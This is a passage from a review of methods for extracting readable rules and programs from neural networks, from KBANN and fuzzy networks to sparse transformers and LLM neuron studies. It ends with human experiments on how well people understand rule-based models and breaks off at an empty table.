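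Each line of a D-RASP program comes from a particular path through the transformer, whereas a TREPAN surrogate has no mapping to the network's internal parts. Pruning replaces the other paths with constants to test whether they matter. This is good evidence that the remaining paths are sufficient, but other subsets might be too, as they were in the small XOR networks. Different random seeds and pruning settings can produce different programs, though Huang and colleagues report that these are often similar.

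Like rule counts, line counts can be misleading, because one line can contain a large table or an unexplained function. This is not a serious problem for the tasks here, which have small vocabularies, but a table with a row and a column for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries.

### Rules for attention in GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues looked for rules in a real language model, the smallest version of GPT-2. They tried to translate only individual features in the outputs of its attention heads, not the whole model.

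They found these features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to express a layer's values as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts on which it is strongly active and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues consider this subjective and often incomplete, and instead derive rules from the head's weights. For any pair of input features, the weights show how much attention a token with one feature pays to a token with the other. They also show whether the token that receives the attention raises or lowers the output feature. This leads to three kinds of rule:

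- A skip-gram rule raises the output when one token follows another at any distance. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule lowers it. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

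Some features need very few rules. One first-layer feature is active mostly when "then" follows "If". Another responds to many texts about cars and needs a longer list of pairs, such as "vehicle" and "cruise", but each pair is still easy to understand.

An autoencoder with 24,576 input features allows about 600 million pairs, so Friedman and colleagues first narrowed these to 10,000 candidates for each output feature. They then ranked the candidates by weight or by measured influence on the output. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The rules did worse in later layers, where features also needed more of them.

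Their evaluation was easy. They sampled 100 features per head, and for each feature chose the 100 passages where it was most active and 100 random passages where it was inactive. They extracted the rules from half of the passages and used the other half to test whether the rules could predict if the feature was active. Random inactive passages seldom resemble the active ones, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, so the test rarely detects when a rule applies too widely. It also leaves out passages where the feature is weakly active.

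For example, one feature is active when "com" follows "://", as in a web address, but is suppressed when the text contains "twitter". This happens because "com" attends more to "twitter" than to "://", and "twitter" slightly lowers the feature's activation. Someone who looked only at the most active passages would take the feature for a detector of web addresses and would be unlikely to notice the exception.

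Such exceptions are common. More than a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor like "twitter", and the share is higher in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor. To test whether distractors cause a feature's activity to drop, Friedman and colleagues added them to passages that activated first-layer features, and the activity fell further with each added copy.

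Size is a problem here too. Each autoencoder for an attention head has 2,048 features, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. At 100 rules per feature, the attention heads alone would require up to 29 million rules. In the first layer the rules refer to words, but in later layers they refer to features that need descriptions of their own.

### Graphs for single prompts

A less ambitious goal is to explain one answer at a time, as EC-DT did by writing out a single path through a tree. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced a method for this in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a replacement, made of sparse features, for a model's MLP layers, ran it on one prompt, and drew an attribution graph of which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer.

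Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". After they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is good evidence of causal correspondence, at least for this step on this prompt.

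The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs are incomplete, because they contain error nodes, which add back the part of the MLPs' output that the features failed to reproduce, without explaining it. Without such corrections, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

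Friedman and colleagues point out that the graphs also take the attention pattern as given. They show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". A follow-up from Anthropic the same year extended the method to attention patterns.

### Do large models offer readable terms?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and similar replacements because they expect individual neurons to be unreadable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes the standard explanation, which is that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. It therefore spreads each concept across several neurons, which is called superposition, and single neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If this explanation is right, a rule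 about a neuron would begin "if the text is about cats or cars or…" and the list might have no discernible logic.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several concepts do not prove it, and sparse dictionaries can find readable features even in a model without superposition.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original examples. The new estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. About 90% of cases have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI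 project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and believes that many apparent mixtures are a neuron's original job plus later extensions. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains how the three are related, but a rule for the neuron would still need to list them all. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

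*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports findings that support the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. What a neuron adds also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

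One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the answer on two unrelated subjects: John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the Gospel of John. Written as a rule, the neuron has a simple consequent and a strange antecedent: "if the text is about a certain password cracker or a certain Gospel, make 'John' more likely". The 1% result concerns the consequent on a given occasion. The antecedents could still be long and varied, so the result is a weaker claim than Cammarata's.

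The two findings also do not cover the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, MLP neurons could serve as readable terms, but attention heads, which read from the residual stream, would still need something like a sparse autoencoder.

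### How well descriptions of neurons work

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of what it does. Using only the description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, so this test has the same weakness as the one for attention rules.

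In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values that a model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly. A person can apply MYCIN's rules or the three-line program without help, but these descriptions are in ordinary English, and turning them into numbers takes another language model, which is itself a black box.

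Tigges and colleagues also found that most activations hardly matter for any given token. When they set the weakest 92.2% to zero for each token in the parts of the model they tested, the model's average prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had earlier shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. They also traced circuits of neurons for tasks including one from Lindsey and colleagues' work.

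Even a sparse computation can involve a large number of neurons, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, reading the descriptions for a single token in the largest model would take more than three days at one per second. Like a fidelity figure, a small rise in average loss also does not show which predictions changed.

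### The parts without a translation

None of these methods produces a rule set or program for a whole language model. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple one exists, because language models learn from text that mixes grammar, factual knowledge and many tasks. Their method has been tried only on models that each learned a single synthetic task, and not on models with the newer position encodings that most current language models use.

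The translations also don't show how the translated parts connect. Friedman and colleagues say a fuller account would need to explain how features from several heads combine, how the MLPs process them, and how rules in one layer feed into rules in the next. DeepRED ran out of memory when composing rules, and composition also accounts for GPT-2 small's 6 × 10³² lines.

Some of the researchers best placed to attempt a full translation have turned to other work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has shifted substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

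Huang and colleagues suggest a more limited target, the small programs that language models may contain for particular algorithmic tasks. Induction heads are the best candidate so far because they do in language models what the copying program does in a small transformer. No one has yet tested whether decompilation can recover other such programs from a language model.

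## Can networks be trained so that their rules can be read off?

The translations described so far start from networks trained only for accuracy, so their rules contain whatever conditions training produced. A designer can instead restrict a network before or during training so that its weights have the form of rules. This can make the rules much easier to read, but it limits what the network can learn.

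### Writing rules into the weights

KBANN, a system from the early 1990s, starts with rules that an expert believes are roughly right. Each conclusion becomes a neuron and each condition becomes a connection. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik usually give each connection a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule requires the condition to be false. If P conditions must be true, the neuron's bias is −4 × (P − ½).

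The rule "A if B, C and D hold and E does not" has three conditions that must be true, so the bias is −10. When the rule applies, the sum is 12 − 10 = 2 and the sigmoid gives 0.88. If one of the three fails, or if E holds, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.12. Larger weights would bring these values closer to 1 and 0.

The program also adds connections with weights near zero, including some from inputs that the rules do not use, so that training can add what the expert left out. The network then learns from examples in the usual way.

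Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned the trained network back into rules of the "at least M of these N conditions" kind that TREPAN later used. Suppose training has left the neuron for A with weights of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 on B, C and D, weights of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 on E and three other inputs, and a bias of −11. The extraction goes as follows:

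1. Group connections with similar weights. Here there is a group of three and a group of four.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the neuron fires. Two of B, C and D contribute 12.2, which is enough without help. One of them and all four of the others contribute only 10.5, which is too little, so the group of four never matters.
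4. Retrain only the biases, to repair any damage from the earlier steps.
5. Write out the rule: "A if at least two of B, C and D hold".

In this invented example, training has relaxed "all three" to "any two" and dropped the exception for E. Because the method treats every neuron as fully on or fully off and alters the network before extracting rules, the rules only approximate the trained network.

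### Finding promoters in DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme binds to start reading a gene. Each example was a sequence of 57 nucleotides, the units of DNA, written as A, C, G and T. Rules from the biological literature required certain letters at two binding sites, called minus-35 and minus-10 after their distance from the start of the gene. They also required a suitable "conformation", or twist, of the DNA. The rules were so strict that none of the 53 promoters among the 106 examples satisfied them.

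The expert's rules were still a useful starting point. With about 15 training examples, KBANN's error rate was within five percentage points of the rate it reached with 80. A standard network needed more than 50 examples to get that close to its own final rate. A network with KBANN's connections but random starting weights did worse than KBANN, so the layout alone did not explain the benefit. On a second DNA task, though, a standard network overtook KBANN by about two percentage points when both had plenty of data. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the expert's rules may have kept KBANN from finding a very different solution.

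The extracted promoter rules were about as accurate as the network, and significantly more accurate than those of every other rule-learning program in the comparison. Nine rules replaced about 3,000 connections. But five of the nine still compare a weighted count of matching letters with a threshold, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

The rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples, but on only 10% of the few that the network got wrong. Since there are only two classes, the rules were right on the other 90%. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes small weights that had adapted to accidents of the training data.

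### What training does to the inserted rules

The extracted rules have readable names because the method assumes that each neuron still means what it meant before training. The neuron for "minus-10" keeps that label however much its weights change. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually quite stable. Training left one of the minus-35 rules unchanged, while most of the others now accept a partial match where the originals required every letter.

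The conformation condition disappeared completely from the rules. Another rule-learning program also dropped it, and a third rarely used it, so Towell and Shavlik suggest that the nucleotides outside the two binding sites matter less than the biological theory implied.

Changes in meaning are more harmful when the task requires a concept that the expert did not name. Training then adapts an existing term to represent that concept, which makes the term's label misleading. Towell and Shavlik recommend at least flagging such rules for review. They also describe a training penalty for weights that move far from their starting values.

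Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim in *Editable XAI*. Their system converts user-written rules into an equivalent network and trains it. The user can let the system adjust only the thresholds or also reorganize the rules. Either way, it is designed to stay close to the user's original rules.

Starting from wrong rules can also prevent a network from learning. Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on an artificial problem where the answer is yes if exactly two of six properties hold. They gave it 15 altered versions of the correct rule, and with seven of them the network could not learn even its training examples.

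ANFIS, which Jang introduced in 1993, needs no extraction but has the same problem with meanings. It is a network whose layers carry out the steps of a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy system, so it remains a set of fuzzy rules throughout training. In its usual form the rules share their fuzzy sets, which avoids the two definitions of "hot" that Andersen and colleagues complained about. But training moves the sets, so "cool" and "hot" could start out centred on 15 °C and 30 °C and end up at 24 °C and 22 °C. The rules would still give exactly the system's outputs, but "cool" would describe warmer rooms than "hot".

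Designers can prevent this by restricting how far the sets may move, which usually reduces accuracy. Sharing the sets also leads to a large number of rules. With three terms for each of 13 inputs, covering every combination would take 1,594,323 rules.

### Łukasiewicz networks

The Łukasiewicz logic that Heiman and colleagues used for ReLU networks can also guide training. In this logic, "a and b" has degree of truth max(0, a + b − 1), "a or b" has degree min(1, a + b), and "not a" has degree 1 − a. A neuron that clips its sum to between 0 and 1 can compute these exactly. With two inputs weighted 1, it computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. A weight of −1, with a suitable bias, negates an input.

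McNaughton proved in 1951 that the formulas of this logic can express exactly the continuous functions from degrees to degrees that consist of finitely many linear pieces, each with whole-number coefficients and a whole-number constant. For example, the formula "a or a" expresses min(1, 2a). No formula expresses the average of a and b, because its coefficients are ½.

Ordinary training produces fractional weights. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compares three ways of pushing them to −1, 0 or 1. One adds a penalty of w²(1 − w²) for each weight w, which is zero at exactly these three values and highest in between, at about ±0.71. Another runs the network with rounded weights while training adjusts unrounded copies. The third uses a fast optimizer, which brought the weights close to whole numbers in all ten runs on one data set but in none on another.

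Even a network with whole-number weights can be hard to read. For example, if a neuron has three inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, and each input is 0 or 1, it fires when at least two inputs are 1. This rule is neither "and" nor "or". Leandro's method splits such a neuron into a chain of two-input neurons and keeps the closest match. The candidates are "(a or b) and c", "(a and b) or c" and the same formulas with the inputs swapped, and each is wrong for one of the eight combinations of 0s and 1s.

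McNaughton's theorem guarantees that an exact formula exists. In this case it is "((a or b) and c) or (a and b)", which uses a and b twice. The splitting method uses each input only once, so the reading is approximate here because of the extraction method, not because the logic is too weak.

Leandro also extends the approach to deeper networks with skip connections. Where a skip connection rejoins the main path, a neuron adds the two values with weights of 1, so it always computes an exact "and" if its bias is −1 or an exact "or" if its bias is 0. The layers in between aren't guaranteed to compute exact logical operations. If a network computes "F or h", where F is the output of those layers and h is the value that skipped them, the rule is of little use unless F can also be read.

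The experiments were not very successful. Average accuracy on six small data sets ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on the method and the data. According to Leandro, only one network could be read without approximation. It was trained on MONK-3, an artificial problem about cartoon figures, and its formula requires that a figure have neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. The formula was 97.2% accurate, but it came from one of ten runs, and the average accuracy across those runs was 71.4%.

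The remaining 2.8% of errors occur because the formula lacks the second clause of the problem's true rule, which accepts any figure with a green jacket and a sword. The formula misses the 12 figures, out of 432 in the test set, that only this clause accepts. Leandro attributes the errors to noise in the data, but the test set lists every possible figure and contains no noise.

Leandro also presents a five-variable formula for heart disease and reports that it is 85% accurate on 61 test patients. This conflicts with the paper's results table, which gives 60.0% for all ten runs of the method that produced the formula. Even if the higher figure is correct, a doctor would need to get used to the formula's connectives. For example, two conditions that each hold to degree 0.5 give 0 when joined by "and".

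### Graph networks that cannot retract a conclusion

A graph neural network works on facts that link objects, such as "Ann works at Acme" and "Acme is in Oslo". It gives each object a list of numbers, repeatedly updates that list using the lists of linked objects, and predicts missing facts. Datalog, a language of if-then rules with variables, can express the same kind of inference, as in "if x works at y and y is in z, then x lives in z".

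Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, studied graph neural networks without negative weights. If their activation functions also never decrease as the input increases, adding a fact can raise a prediction's score but never lower it.

Researchers can therefore prove a rule with a single run. To check the rule about Ann, they give the network a tiny graph containing only "x works at y" and "y is in z". If the network predicts "x lives in z", it must make the same prediction wherever this pattern occurs, whatever else the graph contains. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that each such network is equivalent to a finite set of Datalog rules. In *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023), they extended the result to networks that add up values from any number of neighbours.

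However, these networks cannot learn exceptions. If a network predicts that a bird can fly, it must still predict this when the fact that the bird is a penguin is added to its input. The complete set of rules can also be too long to write out, so it may be more useful to test rules one at a time.

Ordinary graph networks may not follow any such rules. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular design that allows negative weights. The trained models were often highly accurate, but the researchers verified that no Datalog rule held for them on every possible graph. When they changed the training to encourage such rules, they found a trade-off between the number of rules and accuracy.

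### Transformers with readable parts

Huang and colleagues recovered programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. Earlier, *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricted the transformer's design so that the whole trained model could be converted into Python code. Each attention head read particular variables with a limited set of values and attended to a single position. The models learned short sorting and bracket tasks and simple language tasks, such as finding names in a text, but did worse as inputs became longer and vocabularies larger.

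In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value.

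These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) transformers that predict code equally well. For example, the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Removing the small circuits severely harmed the model's performance on the tasks.

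Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers predict mistakes. One model determines how many brackets are needed to close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. The researchers predicted that in a long list the average would become too weak, and the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Geiger and colleagues expect a good explanation to make successful predictions like this one.

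But Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Adding more weights while keeping the same number of nonzero ones improves ability and readability. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

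A small circuit for one task does not explain what its weights do in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore studied individual weights across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short tests to identify such places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". A test passed if restoring the weight only where the test held repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the test did not hold repaired at most 25%.

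| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover when a weight matters but not what it does.

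### Must accuracy suffer?

Rudin also argues that people should use models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions. She considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth. She reports that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are properly prepared and consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of prior offences. The short list of rules that matched COMPAS is one of her examples.

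More generally, Rudin argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible for noisy data about people, where no model can predict very accurately, but it is not guaranteed. She adds that people can find errors in their data more easily with a readable model, which can make the next version more accurate.

KBANN's results partly support Rudin. An accurate set of promoter rules existed, but programs that searched for rules directly did not find it. Towell and Shavlik found it by training a network first, perhaps because training can adjust a network's rules in very small steps. Rudin acknowledges that finding good interpretable models can be computationally hard and take more expert effort.

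Her case is weaker for images and language, where a single pixel or token means little. For images, she points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and that are about as accurate as ordinary networks. "This beak looks like that beak" is easy to understand, but a deep network still computes the similarity. For language, nobody has built a rule-based model that performs nearly as well as today's language models, and weight-sparse transformers suggest that making a model readable can take a lot of extra computation.

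One compromise is to let a network recognize named features and leave the decision to rules. In *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks*, Le, Ma and Straccia (2026) trained an image network to predict 14 standard codes that inspectors use to describe sewer pipes. Nineteen fixed rules, taken from a decision tree, then use the codes to rate how urgent the damage is. This combination improved accuracy by 17.9% over a network that rated the images directly.

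The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the system with codes was trained on inspectors' codes as well as severity ratings. Some codes also appear in only two or three test images. An engineer can check which codes led to a rating and object to a rule, but cannot see why the network assigned a code. In MYCIN, a doctor rather than a network supplied the facts.

### Readable networks and ordinary ones

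Even where interpretable design works, it does not make ordinary networks transparent. If a bank replaces its network with a short list of rules, its decisions become easier to understand, but the old network is as opaque as before. Similarly, people can read KBANN, Łukasiewicz networks and graph networks without negative weights, to the extent that they can, because of restrictions that ordinary networks do not have. The success of these designs therefore cannot support the conclusion that Benítez and colleagues drew about networks in general.

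Readable networks can still suggest what to look for in ordinary ones, as the bracket mistakes did. Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal values into those of an existing dense model. In one test, they changed the sparse model's value for quotation mark type, as if a string had opened with a single mark instead of a double one. Carrying this change over to the dense model made it much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These tests are evidence about the dense model itself, but so far only about one internal value in each of two simple tasks.

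## Do people understand rule-based models better?

Researchers who design readable networks have mostly judged the readability of the results themselves. Towell and Shavlik, for example, called their own rules "somewhat murky". Other researchers have tested whether people who did not build a model can use it for tasks such as working out its output or noticing its mistakes. A model that helps people with one task may not help them with another.

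### Working out the output

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a check of basic addition and said they had fully tried. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression model (a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid) and a small neural network. The inputs had no real-world meaning and were labelled with letters such as a and b.

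Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one case, which is a test of simulatability. For the regression model and the network, they filled in a worksheet that covered every multiplication and addition. They then had to work out what the output would be if one input changed. This time they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in.

| Model | Correct on the first case | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
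|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. On the first case, the small difference between the network and the regression model could be due to chance. After the change, people's answers about the network were statistically no better than guessing. Some people could evidently carry out the network's arithmetic without learning how it responds to its inputs. They also took longer with the network than with the other models, sometimes more than 30 minutes.

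The trees had an advantage in presentation because participants could follow a diagram and compare one number at a time with a threshold. But most exact equivalents of neural networks lack this advantage too. A logistic regression model is the same function as a single sigmoid neuron, so evaluating the neuron's i-or rule takes at least as much arithmetic as evaluating the regression model. Over a third of participants got the wrong answer for one such neuron, even with a worksheet and at most five inputs.

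Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on a case. Following a tree through five tests takes 17 operations, and following it through ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations. Only the networks in the experiment took that many, so something else about networks could also be the cause.

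### Length, new concepts and format

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the rules themselves. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not pause too long. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm.

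Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing one fact would alter whether a recommendation was right. Lage and colleagues measured how each kind of complexity affected the time people needed for a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Range tested | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | about 1 second |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2 or 5 terms | about 2 seconds |
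| One more newly defined concept | 1 to 5 concepts | about 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2 to 5 appearances | no reliable effect |

The effects of length were statistically reliable in only one of the two settings, while the effect of new concepts was reliable in both. None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. But participants made more mistakes when they had to judge the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation.

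Giving a new concept its own name and definition slowed people down by 8 to 13 seconds compared with writing out its conditions wherever they were needed. This is surprising, because programmers and mathematicians use definitions to make things easier. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. But each concept appeared only twice, so writing it out added little text, whereas DeepRED can produce thousands of rules when it writes out the intermediate conditions of a deep network.

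The difficulty that a new concept adds also depends on whether people recognize it. Lage and colleagues mention a study by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes helped people apply rules faster. Doctors were familiar with MYCIN's intermediate conclusions, but the quantities that a deep network passes between its layers are unnamed and unfamiliar to everyone.

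The format of a model also affects how well people understand it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave people the same kind of classification problems in four formats: decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their results in a grid; binary trees; ordinary if-then rules; and oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums. People using tables were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and voted tables the easiest to use. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports that the same experiment linked larger models to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though the link was weaker in some parts of the experiment.

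*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed investment strategies better with trees than with tables. Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people preferred trees without oblique tests. This preference counts against the exact trees of ReLU networks, which consist of oblique tests.

### Convincing rules

People can apply a rule correctly without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They give the example of a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but implausible.

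To test whether shorter rules are more plausible, the researchers generated pairs of rules that covered a similar number of cases but usually differed in length. In the mushroom data, for instance, the rule "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous" covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. A rule with five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, covers 2,192. Neither rule covers any edible mushrooms. The shorter rule is much easier to apply, but the longer one describes the mushrooms more fully.

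Online participants made 1,002 judgments about which rule in each of 158 such pairs was more plausible. The table shows the correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Subject of the rules | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 |
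| Film ratings | −0.01 |

The first two correlations are statistically significant and the others are not. So people did not reliably prefer shorter rules on any subject, and on two they tended to prefer longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 report that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations that listed the evidence from every input for and against a diagnosis, which is closer to how an i-or rule works. This shows only that they found such explanations convincing, not that doctors could use them to predict a model's output.

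People may prefer long rules partly because they misread "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who are not colleagues, but in a rule a case must meet both conditions. To someone who reads "and" in the everyday way, adding conditions seems to make a rule cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated two of the tests with extra entry questions, in which one of the rules had conditions that could not all hold at once. The failure rate on the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. Among those who passed, the preference for longer city rules disappeared, but the correlation for mushrooms fell only to 0.28. Misreading "and" therefore seems to explain part of the preference, although the stricter quiz may also have selected more careful people.

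Participants also gave little weight to how much evidence supported a rule. In another test, on films, Fürnkranz and colleagues told them how many films matched each rule and what percentage it rated correctly. One rule correctly rated 52% of the 995 films it matched, and another 53% of 55 films. People tended to prefer rules with higher percentages, but the number of films had no significant effect. Such readers could easily be impressed by an extracted rule that is always right but covers only one or two cases.

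### Noticing mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it well. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, though one experiment scaled the prices down to typical US levels. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight features of the apartment.

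In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess what the model would predict. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model did this best, while those who could see all eight weights did worse than people who could see none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared in both experiments. A complete and accurate description of a model can apparently be less useful than no description if it contains too much for people to take in.

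They then tested whether people could notice a large mistake. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overprices an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In both experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. The most likely explanation is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment.

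These results come from linear models and people with no training in using them, so rules might work differently. The researchers themselves could easily see from the weights that the model valued bathrooms too highly, which is why they chose the unusual apartments. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone with time to study it than to someone who must judge each case quickly.

### Reading rules and writing them

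Some evidence suggests that rules help people explain a decision without helping them predict the next one. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) compared rule-based explanations with explanations based on past examples. According to *Evaluating XAI*, a set of reading notes on their experiment, the rules helped people identify which factor had decided a case, but neither type of explanation taught them to predict the system's behaviour.

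In a 2026 study, Chen and colleagues asked whether people understand rules better if they can change them. The participants, 43 people from a university, worked with decision trees about income, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read a tree fitted to imitate a network. A second could edit the rules, which the system then converted into a network. A third could also have the system improve their edits. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for 20 cases on each topic.

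| | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
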